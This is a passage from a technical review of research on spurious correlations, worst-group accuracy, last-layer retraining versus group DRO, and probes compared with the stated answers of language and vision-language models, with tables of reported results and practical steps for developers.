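Early stopping keeps the version of the network that had the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On CelebA, it raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 90.6%. But when each network was given a new last layer, the fully trained one scored 90.4% and the early-stopped one 91.1%. Late in training, the network's original last layer became much worse, while its features barely changed. The largest exception was group reweighting on CelebA, where the fully trained network scored 85.4% with a new last layer and the early-stopped one 89.8%.

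In standard training, the features nearly reached their best quality within five epochs. Further training had little effect on their quality, even when it lowered the network's own worst-group accuracy. With group DRO on Waterbirds, however, the features got somewhat worse with longer training.

*Weight decay* pulls all of a network's weights toward zero. On CelebA, networks without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting. With new last layers, those same networks had the highest. A developer who chose the setting by the network's own worst-group accuracy would therefore have rejected the best features. On MultiNLI, strong weight decay damaged the features themselves:

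| Weight decay | Worst group, own last layer | Worst group, new last layer | Probe for negation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |

At a setting of 3, the label had become harder to decode and the spurious feature easier. Both became harder to decode only at 10. The satellite image dataset was the only one where some weight decay seemed to help the network learn better features.

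*Data augmentation* trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images. One such method, AugMix, gave the best features on all four image datasets, but networks trained without augmentation were competitive on all except chest X-rays. Blending pairs of images helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. On satellite images, it lowered accuracy with a new last layer from 42% to 30%, perhaps because the images' fine detail made the blends too hard to learn from. Erasing random rectangles hurt performance on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a rectangle can cover a whole bird but rarely the whole background, which would make the background a more reliable cue.

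### Stronger networks have better features

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on satellite images and 40 on chest X-rays, with a wide range of architectures and pretraining. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after their last layers were replaced, and the relationship was nearly linear.

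The relationship between average and worst-group accuracy was much less regular with the original last layers. Many Waterbirds networks classified about 20% of their worst group correctly, though their average accuracies differed. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy without a new last layer was 51%, from a ResNet-101 that averaged 95.45%. A very large ConvNext averaged 96.2% but did worse than the ResNet-101 on the worst group until it got a new last layer. So average accuracy indicates something about the quality of a network's features, even though it can hide poor accuracy on a subgroup.

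A large ConvNext with standard training and a new last layer reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 90.6% for a ResNet-50 trained with group DRO. Much of the difference may come from the bird classes in the ConvNext's pretraining data. On MultiNLI, replacing BERT with the stronger DeBERTa-Large raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 81.2% with the original last layers and from 73.8% to 84.8% with new ones. DeBERTa-Large had better features and weighted them better.

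The chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is a chest drain, are an exception. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, no healthy patient in the dataset has a drain, so relying on it causes no false alarms. The difficulty is detecting collapsed lungs in patients without one. The groups can't be balanced when one is empty, so the researchers fitted the new layer to all the validation data instead. This raised the worst-group AUC only from 0.688 to 0.716, and the relationship with average accuracy did not hold.

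### Fitting the new layer to biased data

Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data tests whether the core feature is easy to read from the representation, but not how readily a new layer fitted to biased data would rely on the spurious feature. That reliance matters when one developer trains a feature extractor and others reuse it.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran this test on CelebA in *BiasFlow*. They trained ResNet-18 networks in several ways, froze the features and fitted new last layers to the original biased training data. They also fitted balanced last layers and a linear probe for gender.

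They then added a penalty to the training loss to make the features less dependent on gender:

(1/K) Σ ‖μ(y, male) − μ(y, female)‖² / d.

Here K is the number of classes, μ is the average representation of people with hair colour y and the given gender label, and d is the number of features. The penalty is zero when blond men and blond women have the same average representation, and so do men and women who aren't blond. Computing the penalty requires gender labels for the training photographs.

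| Training method | Worst group, own last layer | Worst group, new balanced layer | Worst group, new biased layer | Accuracy of gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.9% | 83.3% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 81.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Standard with penalty | 54.6% | 81.3% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 84.4% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

Without the penalty, the features from standard training and group DRO gave almost the same results with either kind of new layer. Group DRO's lead of more than 42 points disappeared when its last layer was replaced. These results support Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion.

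With the penalty, group DRO's features held up much better under biased refitting, but the refitted layer still scored about 20 points below a balanced layer on the same features. Gender also remained partly decodable. About 58% of the people in CelebA's training set are women, so always answering "woman" would score well below the probe's 72.2%. Equal averages don't remove every difference. Suppose a feature is always 0 for blond women and is −1 or +1 equally often for blond men. The averages match, but any value above 0.5 still identifies a man.

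A gender probe can't replace the refitting test, because making gender harder to decode did not reliably protect against biased refitting. When Deng and colleagues added the penalty to the first stage of DFR, the gender probe's accuracy fell to 67.5%, lower than for group DRO with the penalty, but the new biased layer still reached only 44.4% accuracy on the worst group.

Deng and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show that group DRO's original last layer relied on gender. Changes in optimization, margins or the available information about hair could also have affected the biased layer. The balanced and biased layers differed in fitting algorithm as well as data, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of bias alone. Each result is an average of three runs, and Deng and colleagues did not compare their penalty with closely related methods.

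The protection also had limits. After 30 more epochs of standard training on the biased data, the group DRO network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% without the penalty and from 88.0% to 44.4% with it. The penalty helped when the features stayed frozen, but it made almost no difference to this network once every layer could change. It also removed information that other tasks might need. In the group DRO network, a probe for lipstick lost 20.6 points of accuracy and one for heavy makeup lost 15.3. When the researchers reused the frozen features to detect smiling, the penalty improved worst-group accuracy for group DRO but lowered it for three of the six training methods.

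### Why the two tests can disagree

Group DRO did better under biased refitting in another experiment. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways, then fitted a standard last layer for each on the biased training data.

| Method used to train the features | Waterbirds, biased last layer | CelebA, biased last layer |
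|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.6% | 39.6% |
| Group DRO | 73.8% | 47.0% |
| Group reweighting | 46.6% | 36.4% |

Group DRO improved the features here, especially on Waterbirds. But it also used a different optimizer from the other two methods and, on Waterbirds, twice as many epochs, so the group DRO loss may not explain the whole difference. Reweighting used the same optimizer and number of epochs as standard training, and its features did slightly worse.

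The Waterbirds result is consistent with the balanced test, where group DRO's features had no advantage, because the two tests measure different properties. A last layer trained on biased data relies less on a spurious feature with a smaller scale, as in the earlier worked example, but scale makes no difference when the groups are equal in size. If group DRO makes the background less prominent without making the bird easier to recognize, it would help only the last layer trained on biased data.

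*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) had earlier used a similar test on language models. It took models trained to show less gender bias and retrained their classifiers on the original data. Some became more biased again, so their earlier improvement had been mostly superficial. But in a task that required linking pronouns to people, the models that were least biased before retraining were still the least biased afterward. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that robust training can even make the spurious feature easier to decode. It adds that this isn't necessarily harmful, since the extra information may help a model generalize.

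### Should developers repair the features?

The results of the balanced test support retraining only the last layer. If group DRO mainly finds better weights for features that standard training also learns, developers can get most of its benefit with much less compute. They can also correct an existing network without retraining its other layers. Izmailov and colleagues warn against concluding that spurious correlations are unimportant, because a network with good features still classifies minority groups poorly until someone corrects the weights.

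The biased test supports repairing the features in some cases. For example, a hospital that adapts a shared image model to its own scans may have few examples from rare groups and no labels for the attribute that causes errors. If it fits a new last layer to those scans, it could recreate a failure that the original developer had corrected. High worst-group accuracy in the original model does not rule this out, since group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 86.3% to 40.7% in the biased test.

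The disagreement is therefore largely about who will fit the last layer and what data they will use. For a classifier whose developer controls the final weights, the evidence favours retraining the last layer. For a shared feature extractor, the risk is real, but the evidence for a remedy is weak. Deng and colleagues' penalty gave partial protection on one dataset, but for group DRO nearly all of that protection disappeared when training continued. The penalty also damaged features that other users might want. Where possible, giving later users balanced data or telling them which groups to balance protects them more reliably.

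### Choosing a method from the two shortfalls

Training a new last layer on group-balanced data measures the weighting shortfall directly. The representation shortfall also depends on the best attainable accuracy, which is at least as high as a stronger network's score. As this lower bound, the table uses the best score that Izmailov and colleagues report on each dataset. The smaller networks are ResNet-50 for images and BERT for MultiNLI.

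| Dataset | Own last layer | New balanced layer | Best network, new balanced layer | Weighting shortfall | Representation shortfall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 92.2% | 45.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 22.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 41.6% | 50.6% | 10.2 points | 9.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 84.8% | 5.1 points | 12.2 points |

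Retraining the last layer recovers nearly all of the known loss on CelebA but less than a third on MultiNLI, where switching to DeBERTa-Large without retraining the last layer gives 81.2%. Both changes are worthwhile on satellite images.

A developer could use these measurements as follows:

1. **Find the attribute behind the failure.** Check a sample of labels in the failing group, then look for an attribute that is correlated with the label. The group with the visible problem may not be the right one to balance.
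2. **Fit a balanced last layer to held-out data.** Compare every group's accuracy before and after, using separate test data. If the weighting shortfall accounts for most of the loss, keep the new layer.
3. **If a large shortfall remains, check whether the new layer had enough examples.** Fit it again with half as many from each group. If accuracy drops sharply, collect more held-out examples from the smallest group before changing the network.
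4. **If more examples don't help, change how the network pools its features.** Replacing the plain average with a learned weighting of image positions leaves the earlier layers unchanged.
5. **If new pooling doesn't help, try a stronger feature extractor.** Fit a balanced layer to its pretrained features first, which shows whether it is promising before the cost of full training.
6. **If every network fails the same group, collect training data from that group.** Yang and colleagues found that balancing could not make up for attributes absent from the training data.
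7. **If other people will refit the last layer, fit one to biased data too.** A large drop means that they will need balanced data or different features.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues show why the first step matters. They built datasets in which one attribute was correlated with the label, but more strongly in one half of the data than in the other. In their chest X-ray dataset, the attribute was having a pacemaker and the two halves were men and women. A developer who noticed that accuracy differed by sex might balance the data by sex, but this would leave the correlation between pacemakers and the label unchanged because each sex already made up half of the data.

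Alloula and colleagues found that grouping by the attribute that defined the halves gave worse overall performance than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments across their datasets. On average, group DRO and reweighting with those groups gave 69.4% accuracy in the worse half, compared with 70.5% for standard training. Grouping by the label and the correlated attribute gave 77.9%, and adding the halves to those groups gave 79.2%. Random groups also tended to make performance worse, so Alloula and colleagues advise against using these methods when the cause of the failure is unknown.

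Worst-group accuracy shouldn't be the only measure for choosing a method. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, meaning the lowest precision for any class. Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct. In medical screening, a method could find more cases in a rare group while producing many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues also found that when group labels aren't available, a model's settings can be chosen by accuracy on its worst class. This lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing by worst-group accuracy itself, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

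Some applications can accept more than one possible label, so their developers may not need to change the network at all. Octadion and colleagues had classifiers return sets of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, the sets from one standard Waterbirds classifier contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. With a separate threshold for each group, the sets contained the right label for 85% of images in the worst group. The answers also became less certain, as the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28 out of a possible two.

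## Does the same gap appear in language and vision-language models?

The classifiers described so far end in a small layer with one set of weights per class, as do the BERT models fine-tuned on MultiNLI and CivilComments. A language model that answers in words instead ends in an *unembedding*, which scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary using the same weights for every task. Vision-language models that answer in words work the same way, with an image as part of the input. Researchers therefore compare a probe's answer with the model's stated answer, which they take from the generated text or from the probabilities of the answer options.

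This comparison is harder to interpret than the gain from retraining a last layer, because the probe learns the task from labelled examples while the model usually gets only a prompt. If the prompt asks for 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model reverses the codes, a probe could score 100% and the model 0%, even though the model's only error was in following the instruction.

### Survey answers from demographic groups

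The closest parallel to subgroup accuracy comes from work that uses language models to simulate survey respondents. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the probabilities models gave to each answer option with real people's answers. It specified a demographic group through the answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

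Robbani used survey data of this kind to test Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers. The data covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani measured error as the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps respondents would have to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If 30% of them must move one step, the distance is 0.3.

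Robbani trained linear probes on the model's activations at the point where it answers, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. For groups defined by age and party, the model's own answers were a distance of 0.300 from the survey results, while the best probe's predictions were 30% closer, at 0.211. Across all six pairs of attributes, the probes were 22–30% closer. Adjusting the model's confidence barely reduced the distance (to 0.298), so better calibration doesn't explain the probe's advantage.

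However, a baseline that used no information about the group beat both, with a distance of 0.133. For each question, it predicted the average of the other groups' real answers. The probe was also fitted on those answers, because Robbani held out groups but not questions. It may therefore have learned roughly how people answer each question, which would bring it closer to the survey results without using anything the model encodes about the group.

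To isolate the differences between groups, Robbani ranked the groups within each question by their predicted answers and compared that order with the real one. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sampling error in the survey limits even a perfect method to about 0.81–0.86. Probes on a full layer reached 0.02–0.07, and the model's own answers reached 0.06–0.11. The probes were better than the model's own answers at predicting how people answer a question, but no better at predicting how groups differ.

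A linear probe may be poorly suited to this second task. If the activations represent the question and the group as separate parts that are added together, a linear probe must rank the groups in the same order on every question. But Democrats may agree more than Republicans with one statement and less with another. Predicting this requires combining the question with the group, as the toy representation with s and p required multiplication. The low correlations therefore don't show that the model lacks the information.

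Other models' stated answers also miss differences between groups. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), a baseline that gave every group the same central answer was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 test configurations. The models' median score was 0.832 for accuracy but 0.060 for recovering the pattern of differences.

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang reports a larger advantage for probes. Across 22 demographic groups, their probes matched people's answers 52–66% better than the models' outputs did. They traced the discrepancy to the unembedding, which would make it much like a last layer that underuses its features. But they scored each group's predictions against that group's own answers, so a better estimate of how people in general answer would also raise the scores. Robbani's group-blind baseline shows how large that effect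 can be.

Results on elections are also mixed. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six national elections and found that forecasts from the models' internal representations were sometimes better than forecasts from their outputs.

### Readable, faithfully arranged and used

Robbani distinguishes three properties of information about a group. The information is *readable* if a probe can decode it, and *faithfully arranged* if groups that answer alike also have similar activations. *Used* has the same meaning as before.

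To test the arrangement, Robbani measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the model, then correlated the two sets of distances. Robbani did this at 1,089 places in the network, including its 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The best of 1,024 heads could reach a correlation of 0.34–0.46 by chance, so the results were corrected for the number of heads searched. After correction, the best heads reached correlations of up to 0.63, but only 0.21–0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

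Part of the match comes from the wording, since "30–49" is more similar to "50–64" than to "65+". After Robbani controlled for word similarity, one head in layer 11 still had correlations of 0.35–0.59 for five of the six attribute pairs.

These prompts described a group without asking anything. When Robbani added survey questions, the correlation fell for five of the six attribute pairs, including from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. Much of the faithful arrangement was therefore missing when the model had to answer.

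The model also made little use of the group description in the prompt. Replacing the whole description moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. On one question, the answers of people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for them differed by 1.7 points. In an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the replacement moved predictions by 3.9% of their error.

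Robbani then used activation patching, copying the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. Patching layer 11 had a clear effect only for groups defined by race and political ideology, where it produced 42% of the change that replacing the group's description would. Yet the arrangement of those groups was among the least faithful. The arrangement was among the most faithful for education and income, but patching had no detectable effect there in any layer. Each test used only 12 pairs of groups and mostly changed one layer at a time, so it could have missed information that the model stores in several layers. Robbani ran the patching only on Mistral-7B and measured the probabilities of answer letters, so free-text answers might depend more on the group.

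Unlike the earlier benchmarks, these experiments use subgroups of survey respondents rather than subgroups of inputs with correct labels. Their design also doesn't establish which groups were rare in the model's training data or whether a spurious feature caused the errors.

### Waterbirds in vision-language models

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and a newer model, SigLIP 2, on the standard kind of group failure. Both models turn images and texts into vectors in the same space instead of writing answers. They can classify a bird by whether its image vector is closer to the text vector for "a photo of a waterbird" or "a photo of a landbird". This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no training examples for the task. The text vectors take the place of a last layer.

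In addition to Waterbirds, Zaazou and Thomas used a dataset they built by pasting men and women onto images of construction sites and kitchens. Another CLIP model labeled each person's gender from a cut-out on a plain grey background. As in Waterbirds, the background matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, CLIP | Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | Gender, CLIP | Gender, SigLIP 2 |
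|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% | 48.3% | 64.2% |
| Original features, last layer fitted to biased data | 61.6% | 67.4% | 23.4% | 32.3% |
| Standard training of the whole encoder | 72.6% | 70.3% | 54.2% | 41.2% |
| DFR | 91.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Background-invariant features, last layer fitted to biased data | 92.1% | 93.2% | 75.7% | 75.8% |

DFR started from networks that had already had standard training, so the row above it is the nearest comparison. The two differ by 19 and 22 points on Waterbirds and by 13 and 30 points on gender, so the same gap between features and last layer also appears in these image encoders. The results are weaker evidence about the zero-shot failures, because standard training may have changed the features before DFR used them. A balanced probe on the original features would be a more direct test.

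The method in the last row changes the features. For each bird or person, Zaazou and Thomas pasted the cut-out onto ten random backgrounds and averaged the original encoder's vectors for the ten images, which largely cancels the effect of any one background. They then trained the encoder to produce that average vector for the same object on any background. Afterward, they froze the encoder and fitted an ordinary last layer to the biased data.

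This kept the last layer from relying on the background even when the background matched the label in every training image. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 91.8% for CLIP and 92.7% for SigLIP 2, compared with 24.5% and 21.9% for the original features. As a control, Zaazou and Thomas trained encoders on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels, which gave 71.4% and 76.8%. Varied backgrounds thus account for much of the gain, and the average vectors add to it. The method also raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on natural photographs of two pairs of bird species.

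The method makes the encoder worse at recognizing scenes, and the training needs cut-out objects. It also can't help when the spurious feature is part of the object, as gender is in CelebA's photographs of faces.

Zaazou and Thomas based the method on *additivity*, meaning that a scene's vector is close to the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. In 300,000 composite images, the average cosine similarity between the scene's vector and this sum was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, where 1 means the same direction. But vectors for unrelated images can also point in similar directions. If every pair of images had a similarity of 0.8, the scene's similarity to the sum would be 0.84 even without any special relationship between a scene and its parts. The accuracy results are therefore stronger evidence that the method works than these scores are that additivity explains why.

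### Gaps on tasks without subgroups

Other studies compare probes with models' stated answers. Their results are averages over all examples in a task, so they can't establish a gap for a rare subgroup.

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, tested Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B on four yes-or-no tasks about images of documents, words, shapes and charts. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on these tasks. They fitted a linear probe to every layer and defined the gap as the best layer's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's responses. The gap was positive for every model and task. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, with probes on the last token of the prompt.

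| Task | Model's response | Best probe | Gap | Gap after fine-tuning all language layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0% | 92.8% | 24.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Reading a word | 54.4% | 79.8% | 25.4 points | 16.3 points |
| Parts of a document page | 66.5% | 92.9% | 26.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Comparing items in a chart | 63.3% | 70.5% | 7.1 points | 5.6 points |

Choosing the best layer afterward can explain little of the gap, because each task had at least 6,111 test questions. A bigger concern is that each probe learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples, while the original model had only the prompt. When Kawasaki and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same tasks, the gap shrank by 83% for colours and shapes but by only 21% for charts. A lack of training on the task therefore explains much of the gap in some cases, though longer fine-tuning might have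 closed more of it.

Fine-tuning only some layers often worked better. The smallest gaps, in the order of the table, were 2.5, 10.0, 5.0 and 4.2 points. But each is the best of nine partial settings for its task, and no single setting was best on all four tasks.

The choice of questions may also have favoured the probes. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, got wrong, which removed 78% of the data. A larger model from the same family may well make similar mistakes. If the smaller model had answered the same yes-or-no questions, the right answer would always be the opposite of its answer, and a probe could learn to detect what caused its errors and reverse its answers. In the word task, the wrong options were the smaller model's own misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", so a probe might partly succeed by recognizing odd spellings. Probing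 the same questions without their images would test this.

Unused information can sometimes be detected without training a probe. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* examined language models' output probabilities on factual questions and found that the correct answer was often among the likely candidates when the model answered wrongly or said it was unsure. In these cases, the information had reached the output probabilities, but the model failed to select the correct candidate. Prompts that allowed "unsure" could also suppress correct answers.

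### Does the encoded answer affect the output?

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) also avoided trained probes by using the *logit lens*, which applies a model's own unembedding to an earlier layer to find that layer's top token. Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in an image. Zhang counted an error as "encoded" if the right answer was the top token in any of a range of middle layers.

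By this measure, the answer was encoded in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. The InternVL3 figure is doubtful because half of the model's 200 errors are listed in a breakdown in the same paper as having no such signal.

To test whether the middle layers affected the answer, Zhang then replaced their states with those from a question the model had answered correctly. At the best layer and position, this corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Copying single attention heads did almost nothing, except for one head in InternVL3 that corrected 13 of 50 errors. In a second sample, that head corrected 16 of 50, compared with 7 for random noise of the same size and none for a neighbouring head. The head's output did not favour "yes" or "no". For Qwen, Zhang reports 12,600 single-head tests without a correction, but the listed numbers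 of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, so the size of that search is unclear.

These null results are weak evidence that the middle layers have no effect. Zhang took each copied state from a question with the opposite right answer, so that it couldn't fix the failure by passing on its own answer. If the failed question needed a "yes", the copied state came from a question the model had correctly answered "no". Such a state is unlikely to produce a "yes", even if the model relies on it heavily.

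The "encoded" answers may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the middle layers favour "yes" whatever the image shows. They favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Another of Zhang's interventions fits this explanation. Adding a middle layer's scores to LLaVA's final scores corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Zhang reports no gain in overall accuracy from applying one intervention to every question.

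The wrong "yes" answers most resemble subgroup failures. The version of POPE that Zhang used asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a chair in a room with a table. A model that answers "yes" may be relying on that association, much as a bird classifier relies on water. For these errors, the logit lens almost never found the right answer in the middle layers. A trained probe might still find it, since the logit lens detects only information that the unembedding can turn into the right word.
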